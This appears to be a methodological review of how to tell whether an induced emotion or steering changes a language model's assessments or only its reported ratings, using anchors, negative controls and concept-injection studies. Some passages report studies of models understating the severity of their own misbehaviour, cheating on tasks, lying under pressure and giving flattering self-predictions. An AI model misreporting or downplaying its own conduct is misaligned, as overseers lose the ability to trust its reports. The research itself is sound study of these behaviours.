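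In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the seven violations agreed with the more probable choice in every pair. Coin flips would achieve this about once in 416 attempts, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of 21 choices fit a ranking. The choices were therefore much more consistent than chance would predict, but most of the consistency was weak. In just eight sets, the model gave at least 90% probability to the choice that fit the ranking in every pair, and six of those sets came from GPT-5.2.

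Swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of them, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked the physical harm as the worst of the seven violations under one order and as the second mildest under the other.

Averaging concealed this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each pair's probability over all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the mildest. These rankings matched none of the individual sets. Averaging over the two presentation orders is a reasonable way to cancel a preference for whichever option comes first, but averaging over different scenarios is riskier because it can produce a consistent ranking that describes none of the model's actual choices.

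The comparisons were hard because human severity ratings within a group differed by at most about one point on a five-point scale, and the models answered without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues also didn't check whether the models shared the human ratings. So the results don't suggest that a model would choose inconsistently between one injury and a hundred. They are still a reason to show each pair in both orders, and to check some triples for consistency, before treating a model's choices as an order of severity.

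### Estimates in outside units

Instead of asking for a rating, a researcher can ask the model how many people an accident probably killed or how much the clean-up cost. These quantities have a fixed meaning outside the conversation, so the estimates show how severe the model thinks each accident was, as well as how it ranks them. If a model estimates 40 deaths and the record shows 4, it has overestimated, and the error can't be due to how it uses a 0-to-10 scale.

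Suppose the frightening passage raises the severity rating from 5.8 to 6.9 but doesn't change the model's estimates of deaths, injuries and cost. The model's view of what happened has probably stayed the same, but it may now judge the outcome to be worse, just as a person can come to see four deaths as more terrible without thinking that more people died.

Outside units, such as dollars, help less when no true value exists. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B put dollar prices on small objects such as a plain mug. On average, it would sell the objects for no less than $5.17 but would pay up to $7.89 for them, whereas people usually ask more than they would pay. When a prompt told the model to act disgusted, the selling price fell to $3.18 and the buying price to $4.82. When the researchers steered it with a disgust direction instead, the selling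 price fell to $4.12 but the buying price rose to $10.14. The unit was the same throughout, but the prices depended on the wording of the question and on how the researchers induced the emotion.

### Cases that experts have scored

A researcher can compare a model's ratings with experts' scores for the same cases, checking both their order and their level. The level can be judged right or wrong only relative to those experts, whose scores depend on how strict they are.

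A model can match the experts' order fairly well but give scores much higher or lower than theirs. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so the models look similar by this measure. However, their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). On four sets of English essays, the gap between the strictest and the most lenient model was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people who graded the same essays differed by about 1%.

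Such gaps matter when someone applies a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human scores but failed under those of Nova Lite, a strict model. Repeating the scoring made each model's scores more consistent but did not make them as accurate as human scores.

*Rasch models*, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, estimate a rater's strictness and the property of the rated case together. *Rating the Raters* applied them to nine language models that had rated social media comments on ten items, such as whether a comment is insulting or calls for violence. For two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the formula is

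log(probability of the higher answer ÷ probability of the lower answer) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how much hatefulness the item takes to endorse, α is the rater's strictness (reluctance to call a comment hateful), and τ is the threshold for choosing the higher of two answers. If θ − δ − τ equals 1, a rater with α = 0 prefers the higher answer with odds of 2.7 to 1, while a stricter rater with α = 1 is equally likely to give either. The calculation can separate these terms because each rater judges many comments and several raters judge each comment.

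A researcher could treat one model as two raters, one that has read the frightening passage and one that hasn't, and compare their values of α. This would distinguish a general shift from a change that affects only some accidents. But like the criterion *c* in Zhou's analysis, α can't distinguish a change in assessment from a change in reporting.

The nine models ordered the comments much as the human scale did. Comment scores from a scale built only on the models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.916 with scores from the human scale. All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median human rater, but a single strictness value did not fully describe any of them. They were especially ready to apply the overall label "hate speech" and generally reluctant to endorse the most serious items on the scale, which concerned dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

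On those grave items, the answer categories were also out of order. Moving up to a stronger answer sometimes took less severity than the step before it, so the five answers did not represent five increasing degrees. The models still agreed well with one another on the violence item, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 means perfect agreement), so agreement among raters does not prove that a scale works as intended.

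Putting the items in reverse order also made four of the nine models significantly stricter, and all nine had a lower threshold for calling a comment hateful when it targeted Muslims. Models may rate their own misconduct by a different standard. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models understated the severity of their own misbehaviour. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled one case "low" that an external judge had rated high.

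### Ratings pulled towards the middle

Raters may also avoid the ends of a scale, which makes severe cases look milder and mild cases look more severe. Educational researchers call this *central tendency*. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) looked for it using the Clock Drawing Test. In this test, a patient draws a clock face and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Poor drawings can be a sign of cognitive impairment. They selected 597 scored drawings, about 100 for each score, and gave the models the scoring rules.

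GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, slightly more than the best vision model trained for the task. Its errors clustered at the ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a true score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings with a true score of 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet had the same problem, but worse.

Giving GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each score, reduced its tendency to score towards the middle but did not eliminate it. Its share of correct scores rose from 22% to 52% for the best drawings, but only from 35% to 41% for the worst. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether medical language made the model cautious. Removing that language made the problem worse, and the share of correct scores for the best drawings fell to 5%.

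Part of the pattern is unavoidable. Any error in scoring a drawing whose true score is 0 must be too high, and any error on one whose true score is 5 must be too low, so every rater's mistakes at the ends of the scale are towards the middle. The comparison with the trained vision model partly allows for this. Errors towards the middle made up 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the vision model's.

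Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to how GPT-5 scores, not to what it sees, because it did give some drawings a 5. The results also support another explanation, since GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings whose true score was 4 but to only 22 whose true score was 5. If it had recognised the better drawings and was merely reluctant to give 5s, the better drawings should still have received more of them. Apparently GPT-5 either couldn't tell the two groups apart or used different standards from the clinicians, and either would be a difference in how it assessed the drawings.

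Sunkavalli found a similar pattern in the Portuguese essays. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Sunkavalli also cautions that the essays with the highest human scores include some that the human graders had overrated, so any second rating will tend to be lower. The English essays had two human graders, which allowed a fairer test that sorted the essays by one grader's scores and compared the models with the other grader. The pull towards the middle remained clear in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

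### Reference cases that move with the target

Expert scores tie a model's ratings to an outside standard, but a researcher who wants to know whether a frightening passage changed the model's view of one accident may need only a few fixed cases to compare it with. Gary King and colleagues (2004) developed this method for surveys in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. When they asked people how much say they had in what their government did, Chinese respondents rated their influence higher than Mexican respondents did, even though Mexican voters had recently removed a ruling party and Chinese voters had no such power. The respondents also rated short descriptions of invented people with more or less political influence, which King and colleagues called *anchoring vignettes*. Relative to their ratings of these people, the Chinese respondents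 placed themselves lower than the Mexican respondents did.

Suppose a model rates a warehouse fire 6 without the frightening passage and 7 with it. The researcher also has the model rate three reference accidents, each in a separate request. The table gives two possible outcomes.

| Case | Without the passage | With the passage, outcome A | With the passage, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor reference accident | 3 | 4 | 3 |
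| Moderate reference accident | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Grave reference accident | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Warehouse fire (target) | 6 | 7 | 7 |

In outcome A, the ratings for the fire and the reference accidents all rise by 1. Subtracting the references' average rise from the fire's gives 1 − 1 = 0, so there is no evidence that the model's view of this fire changed relative to the others. In outcome B, the reference ratings don't change, so the fire's adjusted rise is 1 − 0 = 1.

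The basic version of the method records only where the target falls in the order of the references, such as below the lowest, level with it, or between it and the next. Three references give seven possible positions. The fire is between the moderate and the grave accident in every column, so this version would not detect the change in outcome B. A fourth reference with a rating of 6.5 would reveal it. Subtraction is more sensitive, but it assumes that a one-point difference means the same difference in severity everywhere on the scale.

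The references can also reveal a change in the use of the scale that is not a simple addition. Suppose the passage moves the three references from 3, 5 and 8 to 4.5, 5.5 and 7. These fit the line

new rating = 3 + 0.5 × old rating

If the model's view of the fire hasn't changed, it would now rate the fire 6. If it rates the fire 7 instead, that corresponds to 8 on the old scale, so the adjusted rise is 2 points, more than the difference between the raw ratings.

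The method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means the model uses the scale the same way for the references as for the target. *Vignette equivalence* means the model assesses the references the same with and without the passage, so any change in their ratings comes from how the model reports its assessments.

A frightening passage could easily violate the second assumption. If it makes the model judge all accidents to be worse, the ratings of the reference accidents will rise for the same reason as the rating of the fire. The subtraction then removes a real change in assessment, and outcome A looks the same as a reporting shift. An adjusted change of zero therefore shows only that the passage affected the rating of the fire no differently from the reference ratings.

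References on other subjects, such as burnt toast or a late train, are less likely than references close to the target to change in this way and hide a real change in assessment, but they may violate the first assumption. The hate-speech ratings show that strictness can differ between items and between target groups. A model might report higher numbers for accidents only because a concerned tone suits the subject, while its rating for toast stays the same. The researcher would then mistake this change in reporting for a change in assessment.

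If a grave reference scenario is already rated near the top of the scale, its rating may have no room to rise. If the references appear in the same request as the target, the model can also compare the target with them, and the experiments with money show how much this can alter ratings.

Anchoring worked well in one case from the essay audit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had, so at a school that switched versions, pupils' writing would have seemed to get much worse. Sunkavalli corrected each version's scores using 100 essays with human scores, which reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average. Those 100 essays came from the same pool as the rest, so the switch affected both alike. The correction doesn't show whether the newer version judged the essays to be worse or only gave lower numbers, because it removes the difference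 in either case.

Most of the error on individual essays also remained after anchoring. Averaged over the models, the typical gap between model and human scores fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays and to 160 with 100.

### Induced emotion and ratings of harm and wrongness

*Sparks of Rationality*, by Tak and colleagues including the survey psychologist Norbert Schwarz, is the study closest to the example of the frightening passage. The researchers induced emotions such as fear, anger, sadness and disgust either by prompting the model to pretend to be a person who felt the emotion or by steering it with directions derived from emotional and neutral texts. Most of the main results are for Qwen3-4B, which reasoned before it answered, but they also tested larger Qwen models and models from the Llama and Olmo families.

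The experiment tested risk with choices instead of ratings, offering the model either a guaranteed sum or a gamble with stated odds. Without an induced emotion, Qwen3-4B took the gamble when its average payoff was higher than the guaranteed sum and declined it when the payoff was lower. After the fear prompt, it almost never gambled, even when the prompt asked for only mild fear. Steering towards fear reduced gambling more gradually, and the payoff still affected the model's choices.

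Habits in using a rating scale can't explain these results. But the question stated the odds, so the results also don't show that the model judged the gambles to be riskier. After the fear prompt, the model often noted in its written reasoning that the user wanted it to pretend to be afraid, then worked out what a frightened person would choose. Such a choice follows an instruction and need not reflect a new view of the gamble.

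Steering does not give the model an instruction to follow. When Tak and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B only while it reasoned about the gambles, and not while it gave its final answer, its choices often shifted about as much as when they steered it throughout. They do not report this comparison for the moral ratings. Much of the effect seems to arise before the model gives its answer, as with the damaged buildings in Zhou's study.

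The model did rate harm and wrongness. It read short descriptions, such as one of a man who cooks and eats his dog after a car has killed it. It then rated its agreement, on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with statements that the act was wrong, deserved punishment, did harm and had bad consequences, and with the statement "I would engage in this behavior." Tak and colleagues averaged the wrongness and punishment ratings into a measure of condemnation, and disgust raised it with both methods. In a separate set of legal cases, anger led Qwen3-4B to recommend more severe punishment. Across the models, steering towards anger tended to raise blame and punishment when the model reasoned first. Without reasoning, they sometimes rose less, stayed the same or fell.

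The experiment included one check on the use of the scale, presenting each statement once with the answers running from agree to disagree and once in reverse. This guards against a habit of picking the first option, but not against a greater tendency to agree. Because agreement means a higher score for wrongness, punishment, harm and blame, that tendency would raise all four.

The statement about the model's own behaviour could expose this tendency, because agreeing with it means accepting the act. Its rating would rise along with the others if disgust made the model agree with everything, but should fall if disgust made the model condemn the act. However, the tests Tak and colleagues planned for this statement concerned sadness, not disgust.

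They also found that acts the model rated as more harmful received more condemnation, both with and without disgust, so condemnation still depended on what the descriptions contained. This correlation doesn't explain why condemnation rose, because adding the same amount to every rating would leave it unchanged.

Angry people tend to recommend less public assistance for those in financial trouble, but steering Qwen3-4B towards anger led it to recommend more. This often happened in other models too. Tak and colleagues suggest that their anger direction may mix anger at a person with moral outrage. A general tendency to give higher ratings could also explain the result, since it would raise both the punishment and the assistance that the model recommends. However, the two questions had different answer labels, so a tendency to agree couldn't explain both increases.

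Emotion made no reliable difference in the test of stereotyping, but that result can't settle this question. The stereotyped answer was to agree in some cases and to disagree in others, so a general rise in agreement would have tended to cancel out.

Reference cases would have helped more, but Tak and colleagues describe none. Suppose disgust had raised the model's condemnation of eating the dog by half a point. If it had also raised condemnation of paying a bill a day late by half a point, the rise would look like a general change in strictness. If the rating of the late payment had stayed the same, that would be better evidence that disgust had changed the model's assessment of eating the dog.

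## Control measures that should not move

A frightening passage may change the model's assessment of the reference accidents as well as the target, because they are so alike. A researcher can therefore add a *control measure*, a rating that the passage gives no reason to change. Suppose the model also rates the formality of some business letters from 0 to 10, in the same format as the accidents. If the passage raises the mean for the letters from 5.7 to 6.8 and severity, the *target measure*, from 5.8 to 6.9, the model is probably giving higher numbers to everything. If severity rises but formality stays at 5.7, a general habit of giving higher numbers can't explain the rise.

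### Earlier uses in psychology, medicine and taste research

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that a test should correlate with other tests of the same trait and only weakly with tests of different traits. The second property is called *discriminant validity*. Two questionnaires can correlate just because people answer both in the same way, for example by agreeing with most statements. Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations.

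In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) had 41 language models rate statements about themselves, some about distress and loss of control, others about warmth and meaning. The questionnaire had three versions with no sentences in common. Scores for the same trait correlated at 0.84 across versions, and scores for different traits at only 0.27. If the models had differed only in how readily they agree, the two figures would have been about the same.

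Readiness to agree still had some influence. In a second test with more models, the two traits correlated at 0.36, but the correlation fell to 0.03 once Plisiecki and colleagues adjusted for each model's tendency to agree with both of two opposite statements.

Epidemiologists call such checks *negative controls*, a term that Marc Lipsitch and colleagues popularised in 2010. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of flu vaccination in older people. Vaccinated people went to hospital less often during the flu season, but the difference was nearly the same before the season began. A vaccine can't prevent flu that isn't circulating, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with.

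*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two conditions that Lipsitch's group gave for a valid control. The supposed cause must not affect the control, and the suspected bias must affect the control as it affects the target. For the letters, this means the passage must not change how formal the model judges them to be, and any shift in reporting that could raise the severity ratings must also raise the formality ratings.

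The second condition, that the control must share the bias, is easy to overlook. A control that doesn't share the bias will stay the same whether or not the bias is present, so its stability isn't evidence that the bias is absent. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the control should share the bias.

Taste researchers have a problem closer to the one with models, because one person's "strong" may be another's "moderate". In *magnitude matching*, people compare a taste with an unrelated sensation. *Turn Up the Taste* describes one version, in which people choose a sound volume that matches the strength of the taste. In a related approach, people rate both sensations on the same scale. Webb, Bolhuis and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationships Between Common Measurements of Taste Function*, had 65 women rate the heaviness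 of six identical-looking jars and the bitterness of PROP, a chemical that some people find extremely bitter and others barely taste. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.46. Bitterness and heaviness should be unrelated, so Webb and colleagues attributed the correlation to personal habits in using the scale, and used each woman's heaviness ratings to adjust her taste ratings.

*First objective evaluation of taste sensitivity to 6-n-propylthiouracil (PROP)* compares PROP with salt, on the grounds that how strong salt tastes doesn't depend on how well a person tastes PROP. But in the study by Webb and colleagues, the 20% of women who found PROP most bitter also rated salt as stronger than the others did. If these women taste everything more strongly, comparing PROP with salt removes part of the real difference between them and other people. Heaviness is a safer control because it has less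 to do with taste.

### Choosing a control

The control should have the same format as the target, including the scale, labels, prompt length and position in the conversation. Otherwise, a difference between the two ratings may come from the format.

The control should also start at a similar level to severity. If the passage pulls every rating towards 7.3, as in the earlier example, a control that started at 7.3 would not move, and one that started at 9 would fall to about 7.7. In either case the researcher could wrongly rule out a shift in reporting as the explanation for the rise in severity. A control that starts near 5.8 would rise by the same amount as severity.

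The target and control ratings both need room to move. On a 10-point scale, a control with a mean of 9.8 can't rise by 1.1 points. Stated confidence is harder to match, because a target that starts at 92 out of 100 is already close to the top. A control near 92 will do if the researcher expects confidence to fall. To detect a rise as well, the researcher would need harder questions that lower confidence towards the middle of the scale, though many models rarely state confidence that low.

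The control should measure something with no plausible link to the passage. A passage about a fire might affect ratings of how hot a soup is, or of how crowded a room is. Even formality isn't an entirely safe control, because a passage full of slang may make the letters seem more formal by comparison. The model's assessment of the letters would then really have changed.

Finally, the researcher must show that the control can move. Asking for the chance of drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 92 of them red, may not meet this requirement. The passage can't change the right answer, but the model can calculate 92 without judging anything, so its answer may stay the same even when its ratings of less clear-cut matters fall.

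A *positive control* can reveal this problem. The researcher tells the model to use higher or lower numbers and checks whether both ratings respond. If the instruction raises severity by 1.2 points and formality by 1.1, formality is a useful control. If formality rises by only 0.1, the fact that it didn't move after the frightening passage means little. Even a rating that responds to an explicit instruction may not respond to a subtler shift.

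For the severity ratings, asking the model to rate how formal some letters are would detect a general shift towards higher numbers. The researcher could also ask it to rate how boring some speeches are, again from 0 to 10. A high rating is unfavourable for a speech, as it is for an accident, so this control would also detect a tendency to rate everything more negatively. For confidence, the model could rate from 0 to 100 how clearly some sentences are written, with sentences chosen to give a mean near 92. Severity and confidence can't serve as controls for each other because the passage might change the model's assessment of both.

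The passage needs a control as well. Bots and colleagues distinguish between *negative-control outcomes*, such as the formality rating, and *negative-control exposures*, which replace the supposed cause with something that shouldn't have the effect. A neutral passage of the same length and style would be a suitable replacement. Any text may change a model's ratings. Rodionov and colleagues, for example, found that Shakespeare raised confidence in mathematical solutions. Comparing ratings with and without the passage therefore doesn't show that fear made the difference.

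More controls don't always make the result clearer. Bots and colleagues warn that controls can point in different directions, and that averaging them may then hide bias that individual controls show. One option they mention is to rank the controls beforehand by how well they meet the conditions. They also recommend deciding in advance what will count as no change. Otherwise, a researcher could dismiss a 0.3 rise in formality as noise if they hope it is stable, or treat it as proof if they suspect a reporting shift.

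### What each pattern of results supports

The table shows four possible results for the accidents and the letters, assuming that the control meets the conditions above.

| Result | Severity | Formality | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target moves | 5.8 → 6.9 | 5.7 → 5.7 | A changed assessment of the accidents, or a reporting shift that affects severity but not formality |
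| Both move equally | 5.8 → 6.9 | 5.7 → 6.8 | A general reporting shift |
| Both move, the target more | 5.8 → 6.9 | 5.7 → 6.1 | A general reporting shift plus something specific to severity |
| Neither moves | 5.8 → 5.8 | 5.7 → 5.7 | No effect, or ratings that are unable to show one |

If the control ratings, here for formality, rise as much as the ratings being tested, the researcher no longer has evidence that the model's assessment changed, but hasn't shown that it stayed the same. The formality ratings may have risen for a separate reason, such as the slang in the passage. *Negative controls*, a review of the method's pitfalls, makes the same point about medical studies, where bias in the control doesn't necessarily mean that the main result is biased. It adds that a control may stay the same because two biases cancel out.

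If severity rises by 1.1 and formality by 0.4, the simplest correction is to subtract the rise in formality, which leaves 0.7. This assumes that a general reporting shift adds the same amount to both ratings, which researchers can check with the positive control, the instruction to use higher numbers. If that instruction raises severity 1.5 times as much as formality, a general shift that raises formality by 0.4 should raise severity by 0.6, which leaves 0.5 unexplained.

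If the severity rating doesn't change, the passage may still have made the accidents seem worse while lowering all the numbers the model reports. The formality rating would then fall, so a stable formality rating counts against this explanation. However, Bots and colleagues note that negative controls are sometimes poor at revealing errors that make an effect look smaller than it is, and that positive controls may work better. For instance, if the model gives 6 to every accident, neither rating will move. Only a test that should change the severity rating, such as adding deaths to the description, would expose the fault.

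### Unrelated questions under concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used control questions to test whether models can notice a change in their own activations. Lindsey computed a direction for a word such as "bread" and added it to the activations, a form of steering called *concept injection*. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and correctly named the word in about 20% of trials. It never reported one in 100 trials with no injection.

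The injection might have made the model more likely to say yes. To check this, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. Half were factual, such as whether most spiders have six legs, and half were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. The share of yes answers did not rise.

The injection might also have inclined the model to mention bread, and the model might have claimed to detect a thought only as a way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about a concept of its choice. Opus 4.1 could now mention bread without claiming to have detected anything, but its detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials.

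The 20 questions are a weak test for a small bias, because the model is sure of most of the answers. A slight push towards yes might not change its answer about spiders but could change its answer to a question it is unsure about. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. Just two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. The model may have given the extra yes answers because it vaguely detected something odd, or because it became more willing to say yes to a vague question.

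### Closely related questions with false answers

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. When there was one, Qwen reported it in up to 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in up to 31.7%, depending on the layer injected. These rates are averages over several injection strengths.

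They also asked the 20 unrelated questions, with 750 injection trials for each. Without injection, Qwen answered no to 18 of them. For 17 of these, it said yes in fewer than 3% of trials with injection. The exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which it said yes in 22.7% of trials. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three quarters of the time, so the fruit question may have had an unforeseen link to the target. Llama's results were similar, but its yes answers rose most, to 11.2%, for a question about whether snakes have eyelids.

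Lederman and Mahowald also looked at the probabilities of "yes" and "no" inside the models, which can reveal an effect too small to change the answer. In most trials with unrelated questions, injection left the balance between "yes" and "no" unchanged or moved it towards "no" in most layers. When the models denied detecting an injection that had taken place, the balance in the middle layers had often moved strongly towards "yes". These results partly answer the objection that the unrelated questions are too easy to reveal a bias.

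Controls closer to the target gave a less reassuring result. Lederman and Mahowald kept the structure of the original prompt, including the statement that something would happen on half the trials, but asked about things that were plainly false. In 29% of coherent replies at one setting, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without injection, it always answered the cow question correctly.

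The rates for genuine injections were higher at the same layers, between about 30% and 60%. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models have some real ability to detect injections. In terms of the earlier table, both measures moved and the target moved more, but the questions also differed in how believable they were, because a researcher can inject a concept into a model but can't give it hands. If injection makes a model more willing to accept whatever it is told, the model may accept the more believable claim more often without having detected anything.

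In another control, Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen and Llama whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model. The models had no evidence about this, yet at many layers they said yes about as often as they did when asked about themselves. At some early layers they said yes much more often about themselves, which Lederman and Mahowald first took as evidence that the models had direct access to their own states. They later withdrew that interpretation because much of the difference came from the prompt format. The question about the other model came in a longer prompt, and when they put the question about the model itself into a similarly long prompt, its yes rate was low too. With a shorter prompt about another model, the yes rate rose, though it was often still lower than for the model itself.

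Lederman and Mahowald's main finding is that models can detect that something happened without knowing what it was. They tested this by measuring detection and naming separately and looking for changes that affected one more than the other. In one test, they replaced the model's "Ok" near the start of the conversation with the concept word. For Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. In another, they stopped the injection before the reply began. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. If a general readiness to say yes fully explained both measures, we would expect them to rise and fall together.

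### Placebo notes and shuffled directions

Experiments that steer a model need controls for the steering itself, since any disturbance to the activations might change the output. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave eight models notes that attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the models, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. Kumar and Chopra then derived an "authority" direction from activations with and without such notes, and added it to prompts that contained no source.

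At the strongest settings, the intervention changed between 10.6% and 58.8% of correct answers to the wrong one, depending on the model. As controls, Kumar and Chopra tested a direction built from shuffled labels, which had no effect beyond the baseline, and a factual note in the same format, which changed at most 2.9% of answers. Merely disturbing the activations or adding a note therefore doesn't explain the larger effects. The lowest figure, for Gemma-4, is unreliable because a rerun at the same setting produced only 1.7%, and Kumar and Chopra don't count it as a robust effect.

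They also tested whether authority was the cause. A verified source sounds confident and positive, so the direction might have captured the note's emotional tone instead. Removing directions for pleasantness and emotional arousal did not make the models follow wrong sources less often. The direction might also have affected the model's general role as an assistant. The table shows how removing each of three directions changed the share of answers that followed a wrong source, in percentage points.

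| Model | Source direction removed | User direction removed | Assistant direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | −69.6 | −10.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS | −77.5 | −9.4 | +0.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | −64.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| OLMo-2 | −65.9 | −2.3 | −70.1 |

Removing the assistant direction made almost no difference in the first three models, but in OLMo-2 it had as large an effect as removing the source direction. Kumar and Chopra therefore left OLMo-2 out of their causal claim, although the 65.9-point drop would have looked convincing without the control.

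The same experiment measured agreement with a user who claimed to be an expert. In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the user direction lowered this agreement more than removing the source direction did. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction lowered it about as much (37.2 points) as removing the user direction (33.8 points), so the two kinds of deference are less separate in that model.

Any study that steers a model towards fear and measures its severity ratings would benefit from also testing random directions, but these can be too weak a control. Lindsey found that random directions had to be much stronger than concept directions before Opus 4.1 reported any injection, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. A direction for another emotion or for general unpleasantness is more likely to share the side effects of a fear direction.

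### The same question about someone else

If a researcher suspects that a model is modest or flattering about itself, they can ask it the same question about someone else. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations of behaviors such as giving in to pushback, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. They asked each model to predict how often it would behave in these ways under various conditions, and also asked it about "capable AI agents in general".

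When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their own behaviour at 0.24. Their predictions about AI agents in general correlated with it at 0.28, a difference within the margin of error. Other models' predictions about themselves matched a given model's behaviour at least as well, with a correlation of 0.35. The self-predictions therefore seem to reflect little knowledge of the particular model.

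Asking about the model itself changed the level of the predictions. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description of the situation predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the evaluation of capability, where a high rate is good, the predictions for themselves were higher. So the models gave more favourable answers about themselves, rather than lower numbers whenever a question was about them.

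Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons. It also doesn't show that the models privately expected to behave worse than they reported. The models may have reported their actual assessments, which were too favourable. One result does suggest suppression. In a benchmark of misuse, the models gave constant denials when asked about any named model, but gave varied and somewhat accurate predictions about AI agents in general. They evidently had some relevant knowledge that their answers about named models did not reflect.

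Plisiecki and colleagues compared what models reported about themselves with what they reported when simulating a typical person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quarter of the models that scored lowest on distress and similar traits rated their agreement with the distress statements at 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when simulating a person. The quarter that scored highest gave ratings of 0.54 and 0.58. The low-scoring models could give high ratings to the same statements, so their low self-ratings did not come from avoiding high numbers or the topic of distress.

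The training that turns a model into an assistant appears to be one source of the gap. Before it, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 0.47 on this trait, and its ratings as itself and as a person were almost the same. Afterwards it scored 0.08, and its ratings as a person were 0.37 higher than its ratings as itself. Plisiecki and colleagues had to question the two versions in different formats, because models can't follow a chat format before this training, and the difference in format may account for part of the change.

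Plisiecki and colleagues attribute such gaps to training that suppresses certain claims models make about themselves. But people do feel distress, and a model that correctly judged that it had none would also give low ratings for itself and higher ones for a person. The comparison therefore shows that the ratings depend on who they are about, but not whether the low ratings misreport the model's assessment.

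Confidence ratings allow a stricter comparison. The researcher can collect the model's answers, show it the frightening passage, and then ask how likely each answer is to be right, attributing the answer either to the model or to another person. The correct rating is nearly the same under both attributions, because the answer is the same and was given before the passage could affect it. If confidence falls from 92 to 78 only for answers attributed to the model, modest reporting would explain the fall better than a new view of the facts would.

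An unchanged control usually makes a changed assessment more likely. If formality ratings stay the same, for example, the model's assessment of the accidents is more likely to have changed, because a general shift in reporting should have moved formality too. However, a changed assessment of an answer becomes less likely if confidence in another person's identical answer stays the same, because the change should have moved both confidence ratings. Attributing the answer to someone else can itself count as evidence about whether it is correct, as the experiments with verified sources show, so the researcher should describe the other person as no more expert than the model and check that the two ratings start at the same level.

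### Shifts that affect only the target

An unrelated control cannot detect a reporting shift that affects only the target rating. Suppose a developer has trained a model to speak modestly about its knowledge in emotionally charged conversations. The frightening passage triggers this habit, and stated confidence falls from 92 to 78 although the model's assessment of its answers hasn't changed. Ratings of how clearly sentences are written stay at 91 because the training did not concern them. An instruction to use lower numbers lowers both ratings, so the control also passes the test of whether it can move. The ratings would look the same if the model had really lost confidence.

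Having the model rate identical answers attributed to someone else would expose this habit, but not a broader one. If the developer had trained the model to be cautious about all factual claims after upsetting material, confidence in both sets of answers would fall while the clarity ratings stayed the same. Severity ratings would have the same problem if the model adopted a concerned tone for accidents but not for boring speeches. A control closer to the target, such as ratings of illnesses or crimes, is subject to more of the same possible reporting shifts. But, like ratings of the reference accidents, it is also more likely to move because the model's assessments have changed.

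## Changing the response scale

Changing the response scale can detect some reporting shifts that affect only the target, which an unrelated control can't detect. The researcher asks the same question about the same accident and changes only the numbers or words available for the answer. If the model has a stable assessment of the accident, its answers on different scales should agree after conversion to the same units. If it has a habit of writing certain numbers, it will tend to keep writing them even when they mean something else.

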